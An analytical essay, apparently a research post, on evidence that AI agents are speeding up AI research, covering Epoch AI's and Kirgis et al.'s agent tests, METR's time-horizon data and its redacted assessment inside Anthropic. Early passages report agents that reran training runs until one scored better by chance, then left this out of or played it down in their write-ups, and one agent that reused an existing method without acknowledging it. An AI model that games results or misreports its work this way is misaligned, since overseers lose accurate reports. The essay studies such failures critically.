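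On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded out-of-scope improvements. Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement, according to the full report by Owen (2026).

Both agents had also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left its own out. Delegating saves much less time when someone has to check every result carefully enough to catch this.

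Epoch AI compared the agents with one successful paper, not with researchers who had the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Most researchers would probably also fail to match a good new method, so the test does not show that agents are worse than a typical researcher at inventing methods. The results of two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, are stronger evidence of a weakness. Both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, yet they still fell short of its result. Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. So the agents had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one.

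In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model normally receives. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to cover its running costs, separate credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded Claude's papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

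The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, so even people who study agents for a living underestimated them. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early ideas.

The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgment. They dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and identified many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the project. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software, Sol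 spent the money in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The faults were so basic that none of this seems likely to have changed the grades. Both papers ran over the page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. A bigger uncertainty, which the team acknowledges, is that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research of this kind.

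### Why METR's results look better

AI looks far more capable in METR's measurements from November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months, which means growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

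METR also included tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse on them. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are also improving at hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level.

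Agents may be good at well-specified work and bad at open-ended work. This fits METR's results and the two rejected papers. There is also good reason to expect it, because developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer.

But it does not explain Epoch AI's result. Sol and Fable 5 had a clear score to improve and could measure their progress as they went, yet they found nothing comparable to SDPO. OpenAI has described a more impressive result, reported by The Decoder, in which Sol worked from a fairly underspecified prompt and on its own post-trained a smaller model called Luna (post-training is the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one). So the precision of the request does not explain why Sol did better at OpenAI. The difference may be that OpenAI already had methods for post-training a model,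 while Epoch AI wanted a new method.

The length of the work could also explain much of the disagreement. A three-month research project takes about 480 working hours, roughly 18 times METR's 27-hour horizon. Judging by METR's results, agents would usually fail at it. Closing that gap would take just over four doublings, or about 15 months at METR's pace. If length is the main obstacle, agents should complete about half of such projects by early 2028. If they instead lack a kind of judgment that doesn't improve along with their coding, they will keep failing. The agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues quit early with money left, which suggests that poor judgment is at least part of the problem. Repeating the experiment every few months with new unpublished papers would help show which explanation is right.

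There are also reasons not to read too much into the horizon itself:

- METR (2026) has pointed out that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes months requires collaboration. In January, none of its tasks involved going back and forth with a person.
- Equal multiples are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the rise that Anthropic cites from March 2024 to March 2025, from four minutes to an hour and a half, fell in this easy stretch.
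- The level is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

The trend may not hold for work inside the companies either. Naam found that the length of in-house tasks AI could complete with 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart. At Google, benchmark scores predicted a task length 41 times the in-house figure, a larger gap than at OpenAI.

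Together, the tests make it believable that agents do much of the engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI. They are strong evidence against any claim that the models tested in 2026 could run AI research without people, though neither company has made that claim.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can also look for a speedup in the published scores of successive models. Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus between November 2025 and May 2026, but release dates alone are poor evidence because a company can release more often by making each update smaller.

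A single benchmark stops being useful once models get close to the maximum score. Jack Clark of Anthropic, in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), notes that Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems. He takes this as a sign that AI can automate a major part of AI research. A perfect successor could gain only 6.1 points, so SWE-Bench can no longer show how fast models are improving.

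A capability index does not saturate in this way. Anthropic's chart shows its index rising from about 153 for Opus 4.6 in early February to about 161 for Mythos Preview in early April. At the earlier rate of almost 16 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken six months instead of two.

The estimated acceleration depends on where one places the break in the trend. With the break at Opus 4.5, Anthropic calculated that progress went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. Moving the break by less than three months more than doubled the estimate because the later line is based on so little data.

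Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it was back on the old trend. One would expect this if most of the jump came from the size of Mythos Preview, which belonged to a new and larger family of models than Opus, but also if Mythos Preview arrived too late to help build Opus 4.7.

More computing power could produce the same curve as better research. In the example from Anthropic's scaling policy, doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold scaleup in a year. A company could reach that by increasing either computing power or algorithmic efficiency 27-fold while the other grows by its usual factor of three (27 × 3 = 81). Outsiders could tell which had happened if they knew how much computing power each model took to train, but they have no reliable figures for recent Claude models.

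Later data suggest that progress jumped and then continued at a faster rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's November chart, which includes unreleased models, and finds that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before fits the data quite well.

Even a lasting change in slope might not come from AI doing research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks some of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier, as when reinforcement learning began to produce gains, although he believes AI has also added a lot of research labour. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks that are hard to check, because benchmarks cover mostly programming and mathematics. A high score on an index does not guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models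 real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index.

### What outsiders miss

Staff at a developer can use models that outsiders have never seen. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models, and METR warns that it may publish a measurement some time after a model's release or skip the model altogether.

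A released model may also be weaker at AI research than the version staff use. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Unless Epoch AI had a version without those limits, its 2% result for Fable 5 may be a poor measure of what the model can do for Anthropic's researchers. In late June 2026, outsiders had no access to Fable 5 at all because a US export-control directive had taken it off the market, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

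Developers also have far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent $3,000 over six days, or $500 a day, while OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 a day in October at list prices. A cluster of 10,000 chips would use up Epoch AI's 3,000 GPU-hours in 18 minutes. A larger budget probably would not have helped the agents that left most of theirs unspent, but it might have helped in Epoch AI's test, where an agent could try many ideas and keep the best.

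Finally, a speedup takes time to show up in public. If Anthropic's index had been rising by 16 points a year and the rate doubled, the doubling would add about 1.3 points a month. If models reach the public three months after Anthropic finishes them, then six months into the doubling outsiders would see models only about 4 points above the old trend. Mythos Preview alone was more than 5 points above it. Outsiders could therefore need months to distinguish a real doubling from the effect of one unusually large model.

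Negative results go out of date for the same reason. By the time Epoch AI had written up its test, there were newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, so Epoch AI will need a different unpublished method to test the next ones fairly.

### Amodei's forecast about code

Outsiders can check a dated forecast without any access. On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. The deadline for the first forecast was September 2025.

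Amodei did not limit the forecast to any company, and it was badly wrong about code in general. Even at Google's AI lab, AI was writing only a little over 75% of production code in October 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

In October 2025, Amodei defended the forecast by saying that it had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel much the same in February 2026, and added that writing 90% of the lines was a weak criterion and very different from replacing 90% of software engineers. That distinction is fair, because he had said in the original talk that programmers would still need to specify what the software should do. But a forecast limited to some companies would have been much easier to meet than the one he made.

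Whether the prediction came true even at Anthropic depends on whether scripts and experiments count. For merged code alone, Anthropic still reported only "over 80%" in June 2026, nine months after the deadline, and it would presumably have written "over 90%" if its data had supported that figure.

Still, Amodei was right about the direction and not very far off on the timing at his own company. Before February 2025, Claude had written only a few percent of Anthropic's code. In May 2026, Clark wrote in Import AI that the vast majority of people he met at frontier labs and around Silicon Valley coded entirely through AI. Those people are not typical programmers, but a forecast that AI would write less than half of Anthropic's code until 2027 would have been less accurate than Amodei's.

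One forecast should not change a reader's opinion of a speaker very much. A reader might think Amodei is equally likely to be a careful forecaster, who is right 70% of the time, or a careless one, who is right 30% of the time. A single miss would then lower the probability that he is careful from 50% to 30%, and a single hit would raise it to 70%.

Amodei's missed forecast is a reason to expect developments later than he predicts. It is a much weaker reason to doubt Anthropic's measurements of its present work, which many of its employees could contradict. His defence of the forecast is more relevant to those measurements, because he defended a claim about all code by narrowing it to a few companies. A reader who sees a percentage from Anthropic therefore has reason to check whose code it covers and which kinds.

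Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was more open about a similar miss. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. He wrote that progress had instead been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. He could say how far progress had fallen short because he was using METR's time horizon, a measure he did not control. OpenAI's "research intern" goal also had a date but set no minimum success rate, so OpenAI could hardly miss it.

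## What METR found with access inside Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, METR examined the strength of Anthropic's unreleased models, the growth of its computing power and its researchers' use of agents, none of which can be judged from released models. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result, at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

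### Terms of access

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR called the access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The access included metrics from reinforcement learning and from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. METR also saw Anthropic's analyses of its speedup and its forecasts for a future model.

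Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Nobody outside Anthropic could have caught an inflated score, because outsiders can rerun benchmarks only on released models. However, the estimate does not depend much on those scores. A recent Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and Mowshowitz points out that adding the newest internal models raised the figure only to about 1.9.

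Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens (the units of text that AI developers charge for), which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence METR could see and publish, and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR disclosed several possible threats to its independence. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also wrote that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

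METR cannot force a company to open its records, so it depends on goodwill. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower its estimate, because Anthropic could use a high figure with investors and a low one under its own safety policy. Dependence is more likely to have affected which questions METR could pursue, as it did with the dropped check.

Anthropic's earlier terms for evaluators were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed another part of the August risk report for METR. Their only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would have employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of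 its risk assessments. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese-language article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). If a company can veto reviews, the public may see only the favourable ones. The power to redact may still let a company hide the reasons for a verdict, but not the verdict itself.

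### How METR estimated the rate of progress

METR used Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. The assessment also gives the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so unreleased models can go on the same timeline as released ones. METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose by about 29 points a year in the later period, according to dprkay's reading of METR's graph. That rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, which implies that scores had been rising by about 15 points a year.

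METR's 95% interval for that ratio, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for the choice of which models to include or for the assumption about how difficulty is distributed among a benchmark's tasks. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

A hypothetical example shows how one assumption can matter so much. Suppose a benchmark score is the share of tasks within a model's ability, and a developer's best score rises from 50% to 80% in one year and from 80% to 95% in the next.

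- If difficulty is spread evenly, ability rises in step with the score. The second year's gain is 15 points against 30, or half as much as the first.
- If difficulty follows a logistic curve, with many medium tasks and few extreme ones, a score of *p* corresponds to an ability of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Ability rises by 1.39 in the first year and 1.56 in the second, or 1.12 times as much.
- If there are many more extremely hard tasks, as in a Cauchy distribution, the second year's gain is 3.6 times the first.

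The same scores can therefore show either a slowdown or a large acceleration. The problem gets worse as models approach a benchmark's maximum score, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make the true acceleration smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case comparisons with other companies' models could be misleading and 1.9 would be the better guide. The difference matters a lot because an acceleration of 1.4 times is well short of a doubling.

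Because of the newer unreleased models, METR considered a lasting speedup more plausible than a single jump at Mythos Preview. If progress jumped and then followed a moderately steeper line, the slope of that line depends on when Mythos Preview began to help. If the model took ten weeks to have an effect, dprkay finds that progress afterwards was 1.69 times as fast as before. Some delay is likely, since training takes time and researchers need to learn how to use a better model. dprkay guesses that METR is right about the current rate but that the speedup for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5.

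METR based its best guess, "around twice" the historical rate of progress, on both the index and evidence that Anthropic redacted. The range around that guess is very wide, and METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the historical rate would not have been surprising. A year of work would bring under sixteen months of past progress at the lower rate and three years at the higher one.

### Whether larger training runs explain it

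METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". If the computing power used in training triples every year, it adds the same amount to progress each year, and the capability index rises in a straight line. For computing power to make the line steeper, it has to grow faster than before. In the example from Anthropic's scaling policy, it would have to grow 27-fold a year instead of threefold to double the rate of progress by itself. Anthropic's real figures are secret, but anyone who could read its records would easily notice a change near that size. METR's confidence on this point is therefore easier to accept without seeing the evidence than its estimate of AI's contribution.

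The finding does not rule out computing power as a partial explanation. dprkay suggests that METR may have meant only the steeper slope, in which case Mythos Preview's unusual size could still explain much of the jump. Anthropic might also have run more experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. It could have done so by moving chips from safety work to capabilities, and the check that Anthropic dropped might have shown whether it did.

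Factors other than AI may also have contributed to the speedup. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes in its assessment mentioned hiring, as dprkay notes. One ranked it above every other cause, and the other put it in the top two. Anthropic redacted another explanation, one researcher's "favored interpretation", leaving only a label identifying it as a factor other than AI. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

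nostalgebraist, who thinks that Anthropic may simply have caught up with OpenAI's training methods, adds an argument from the industry as a whole. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. If AI agents had caused a second doubling on top of the one from new training methods, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they were before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have had one doubling.

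METR accepts part of this, since it judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it thinks AI has since become the main cause. Continued fast progress doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI's faster pace also continued after 2024, and agents were at first too weak to explain it. A record of where individual improvements came from and what researchers could have done without AI could settle it. METR may well have seen something like this, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted, as Cotra points out, so readers have only METR's judgment for the most important claim, that AI has become the main cause.

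### From a doubled rate to AI's contribution

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate.

The progress multiplier is lower, at 1.67, because it is measured against the rate Anthropic would reach without AI, which is 1.2 times the old rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into an AI speedup of about 1.7.

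The difference between 1.67 and 1.8 is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's two estimates. This table gives the progress multiplier for other combinations:

| Rate of progress compared with the old rate | AI causes 50% of the increase | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.14 | 3 |

METR stated more firmly that AI accounts for a majority of the increase, which could mean little more than half. Together with the doubling, that implies a multiplier of at least 1.33, even without the 80% figure. Claude Code came out in February 2025, so the baseline already included some AI use, and a comparison with no AI at all would give somewhat higher numbers.

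METR mostly describes AI helping people get more done. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that some experiments had not been worth a day or two of coding before, and that staff now test many more ideas with AI's help. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

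This fits the outside tests, in which agents were good at engineering and bad at open-ended research. It also means a doubling, if real, did not require AI that could replace researchers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

### The twelvefold Slack polls

In October, Anthropic staff voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls on how much their strongest internal model sped up their work. Brinsa reports that the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

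The twelvefold figure is consistent with METR's "around twice" because it measures researcher uplift, while METR's figure measures the rate of progress. Under the assumptions Cotra uses, software advances speed up with the square root of labour, so a true uplift of 12 would make software advance about 3.5 times as fast. Overall progress would then be 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, which is within METR's range.

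Cotra also argues that the uplift has to keep growing to hold progress at the faster rate. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and each further one takes more work. Hiring and more computing power used to make up for this, but Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so the additional labour has to come from AI. She estimates that after several months of fast progress, Anthropic might need an uplift of about 10 to sustain a doubled rate of progress, and says this matches the polls surprisingly well.

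The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the polls could be wrong by a very large factor. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, or by about 40 percentage points of time saved. Correcting by the factor reduces an uplift of 12 to 8, which by the same formula makes overall progress 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast. Correcting by percentage points reduces it much further. Working 12 times as fast means spending 92% less time, and subtracting 40 points leaves 52% less, an uplift of 2.1. Progress would then be 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The polls are compatible with both a doubling and a modest speedup, so they give little evidence for one over the other.

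### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statement in August, that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of 2, with the private estimate of just under 2. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in the public statement because models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. This is 1.5% below 2, a difference too small for anyone in this field to measure.

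Suppose Anthropic's central estimate was 1.95 and its error was normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. There would then be about a 43% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would lower that chance, though probably not enough to justify an unqualified "not yet". Its reassuring public statement left out how close the call was, although it didn't invent anything. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released about six weeks before METR's assessment, was more informative in one respect. Mowshowitz reports that it put the speedup at 1.5 or more, which rules out the smaller speedups that "not yet by a factor of 2" would allow.

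A second difficulty is that the public sentence is about the progress multiplier, which compares Anthropic's speed with what it would be without AI, while METR's headline compares Anthropic with its own past. The multiplier is 1.67 on METR's October figures, so Anthropic could have repeated "not yet by a factor of 2" in November without contradicting METR.

The same ambiguity makes it unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its early warning threshold, the level at which its policy calls for further safety work and scrutiny. One condition is that capabilities improve at double the rate Anthropic "would otherwise expect". METR's estimate of around 2 roughly meets this condition if the phrase refers to the old trend, but 1.67 falls short if it refers to the rate without AI. The policy also requires double the fastest earlier rate sustained without much help from AI, so an unusually slow baseline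 would make the threshold seem closer than it is. The other condition is easier to meet, since AI only has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling.

In the review of the August report that it published with the assessment, METR said only that it was "plausible" that the July models had crossed the threshold. Cotra was more definite, but she was reading METR's findings about October, three months later, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text. "Plausible" seems to describe the public evidence better, because METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9.

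### Dissent, OpenAI's data and readers' reactions

Most of the METR team agreed on "around twice". Some disagreement is unsurprising, given that METR says the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The range of 1.3 to 3 is probably a better guide than the headline figure to what informed people could believe after seeing the private data.

METR's prior expectations make the result somewhat more credible. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR had also published the best-known evidence that AI slowed programmers down, which eases the concern that an evaluator who studies the dangers of AI might be inclined to see acceleration.

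The assessment covers only one company. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's November data should count against the assessment. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if agents had nearly doubled progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a similar effect. Use of coding tools at OpenAI rose by about 900% from July, and code per contributor also rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

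This objection is reasonable, but the number of experiments is not a good measure of progress. Researchers with a fixed amount of computing power may run the same number of experiments but choose and build them better. OpenAI also reported that its models' ability to predict its own code improved about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, which is evidence against the objection. Neither result is strong evidence of how much of the credit belongs to AI, so the objection should lower confidence in METR's conclusion slightly. An assessment inside OpenAI on similar terms would be a much better test.

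Several forecasters expected much faster change because of METR's report. Cotra called it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculated that a speedup of 1.7 was five months ahead of AI 2027, their scenario of very rapid AI progress. They also forecast when AI would reach the level of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. The most bullish had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. All of them now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They warned that they had written quickly and might have made modelling errors.

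Davidson also moved strongly towards an earlier date for full automation, because he had underestimated how good AI already is at AI research and how quickly it is improving. He moved only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. Part of the case for that acceleration is that extra labour seems to have roughly doubled the speed of progress without a matching acceleration in computing power. Some economists think research is so limited by its scarcest input that extra labour would achieve little. Such a doubling would rule out the strongest version of that view, but not a later shortage of computing power. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

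Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly. He had already believed what people at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying, and he thinks anyone who changed their views a lot had previously made a mistake. That may be true, but people who had discounted the companies' statements because of the companies' motives had good reason to change their minds when METR broadly supported those statements.

How far readers should change their views depends on how much they trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see. In the second version of his analysis, published on 18 November, Davidson added the condition that the strong update followed "if we take the METR report at face value".

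Anthropic's agreement with METR's conclusions adds little independent evidence for them, because Anthropic had supplied the data and had privately reached a similar estimate before METR finished. Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a letter of 4 December to a committee of the UK Parliament that had asked for the full text, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland said that the company broadly agreed with the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

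## What confidentiality hides and ways around it

Anthropic could settle much of the argument about AI's contribution by publishing a record of its largest recent improvements, though the record would also be valuable to competitors. It would have to cover what each improvement was, how much it raised the model's ability, how much computing power it took, and whether a person or an agent had the idea.

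Suppose an agent discovers a change to the training data that makes a training run 20% cheaper. If the developer publishes both the change and the saving, rivals can make the same change within weeks. If it leaves out what the change was, outsiders can't test whether it saves 20% or whether the agent took it from an old paper. If it also leaves out the 20% figure, readers can't tell whether the discovery was major or minor. The developer can still safely say that an agent improved the training data, but that is hardly any evidence that AI is accelerating its research.

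The same problem arises when a developer credits people rather than AI. When Anthropic credited human research for the jump at Mythos Preview, it called the details "research-sensitive" and shared more of them only with outside reviewers. Anthropic was arguing that AI had not sped up its progress much, so secrecy can also hide evidence against a speedup. It may even be harder to prove in public that AI did not help, because a sceptic would want to see all of the project's records.

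Anthropic could have offered some evidence without revealing the idea, though, such as the quarter in which a researcher first wrote it down and the Claude model staff were using then. If the idea dated from a time when agents were much weaker, Anthropic's account would be more believable. Agents might still have done much of the later work of making the idea succeed.

### What each kind of data would prove and give away

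Figures for training computing power would help to separate gains from better research from gains from more chips. Under Cotra's assumptions, dividing a model's capability by its training computing power gives the efficiency of its methods. Suppose a new model has 30 times the effective scale of the last one. If it took 10 times the computing power to train, better methods account for a factor of 3. If it took 3 times the computing power, they account for a factor of 10.

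A rival can make the same comparison with its own models. If it needed three times as much computing power to reach the same score, it learns that a threefold saving is possible and worth looking for. It doesn't learn how to achieve that saving, and it may already have had a fair idea of how much computing power the other developer used. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that Mythos Preview took around 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations to train.

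Internal benchmark scores show that models improved, and when, but not why. Competitors can use them to tell how strong the next release will be, though this matters less once the model is public. Measurements taken during training can reveal more, because they show which stage of training improved. If competitors see that most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, they know to assign their own researchers to it.

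Outsiders could test an improvement directly only if they had the training methods and could try them. But those methods are also the most valuable thing a developer could give a rival, who would get the improvement without paying for the failed experiments that led to it.

Forecasts can show whether a developer understands its own progress. Suppose Anthropic predicts a future model's score on the assumption that agents double its researchers' output, and the finished model gets that score. This result would give the assumption some support, although the assumption could still be wrong if another error offset it. But competitors would learn from a published forecast what to expect and when, and investors might treat it as a promise, which is awkward for a company about to sell shares.

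Records of staff time are probably the safest to publish. They could show how long researchers spent coding, waiting and checking before and after they had agents. Readers need this information to estimate researcher uplift. A competitor would learn little from the overall percentages, but a breakdown by project would reveal which research the company is prioritizing. Even perfect time records would not show that the models were improving faster.

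### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

In METR's November assessment, Anthropic mostly allowed evidence that progress had sped up but removed most evidence of the cause. METR could publish the capability index, including scores for unreleased models, and its finding that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The assessment also doesn't break down the acceleration, or AI's share of it, by stage of training.

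METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. METR wrote that either the table or a note in the text covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they can't judge how strong it was.

Redactions do not always matter this much. METR also withheld material from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". Sato, writing for METR, said that none of these redactions had affected its conclusions. By contrast, Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers of the Anthropic assessment had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

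Having to trust METR's judgment is a bigger problem than having to trust its honesty. Cotra argued in September that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on hard scientific questions. They could then also tell competent evaluators from careless or overly friendly ones. METR came closer to allowing this in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It did not publish its prompts or code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could.

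The Anthropic assessment falls well short of that standard on its most important question, how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Much of the redacted evidence was open to interpretation, so an honest evaluator could have read it and reached a different conclusion.

### Whether the secrecy protects the public

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. In Anthropic's letter to Parliament, White gave the same two reasons and called the result "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it.

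The two reasons are hard to separate, since a method is commercially valuable largely because it would help a rival. Anthropic's earlier wording fits the commercial reason better. Three weeks before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, such as "compute or training information".

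The public-interest reason for confidentiality is still serious. If several developers can build dangerous systems and one of them learns how to move faster, everyone may have less time to make those systems safe. Competitors would certainly read any published details. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who study other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports, and says public documents are the main way competitors learn about each other's work.

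But Anthropic still uses the methods it keeps secret, so secrecy slows only its rivals. The public benefits only if Anthropic is more careful than a rival with the same methods would be, or uses some of its lead to work on safety. Anthropic has called for companies to "pace the frontier", which fits the public-interest reason for secrecy, but it expects to slow down only if its competitors verifiably do the same.

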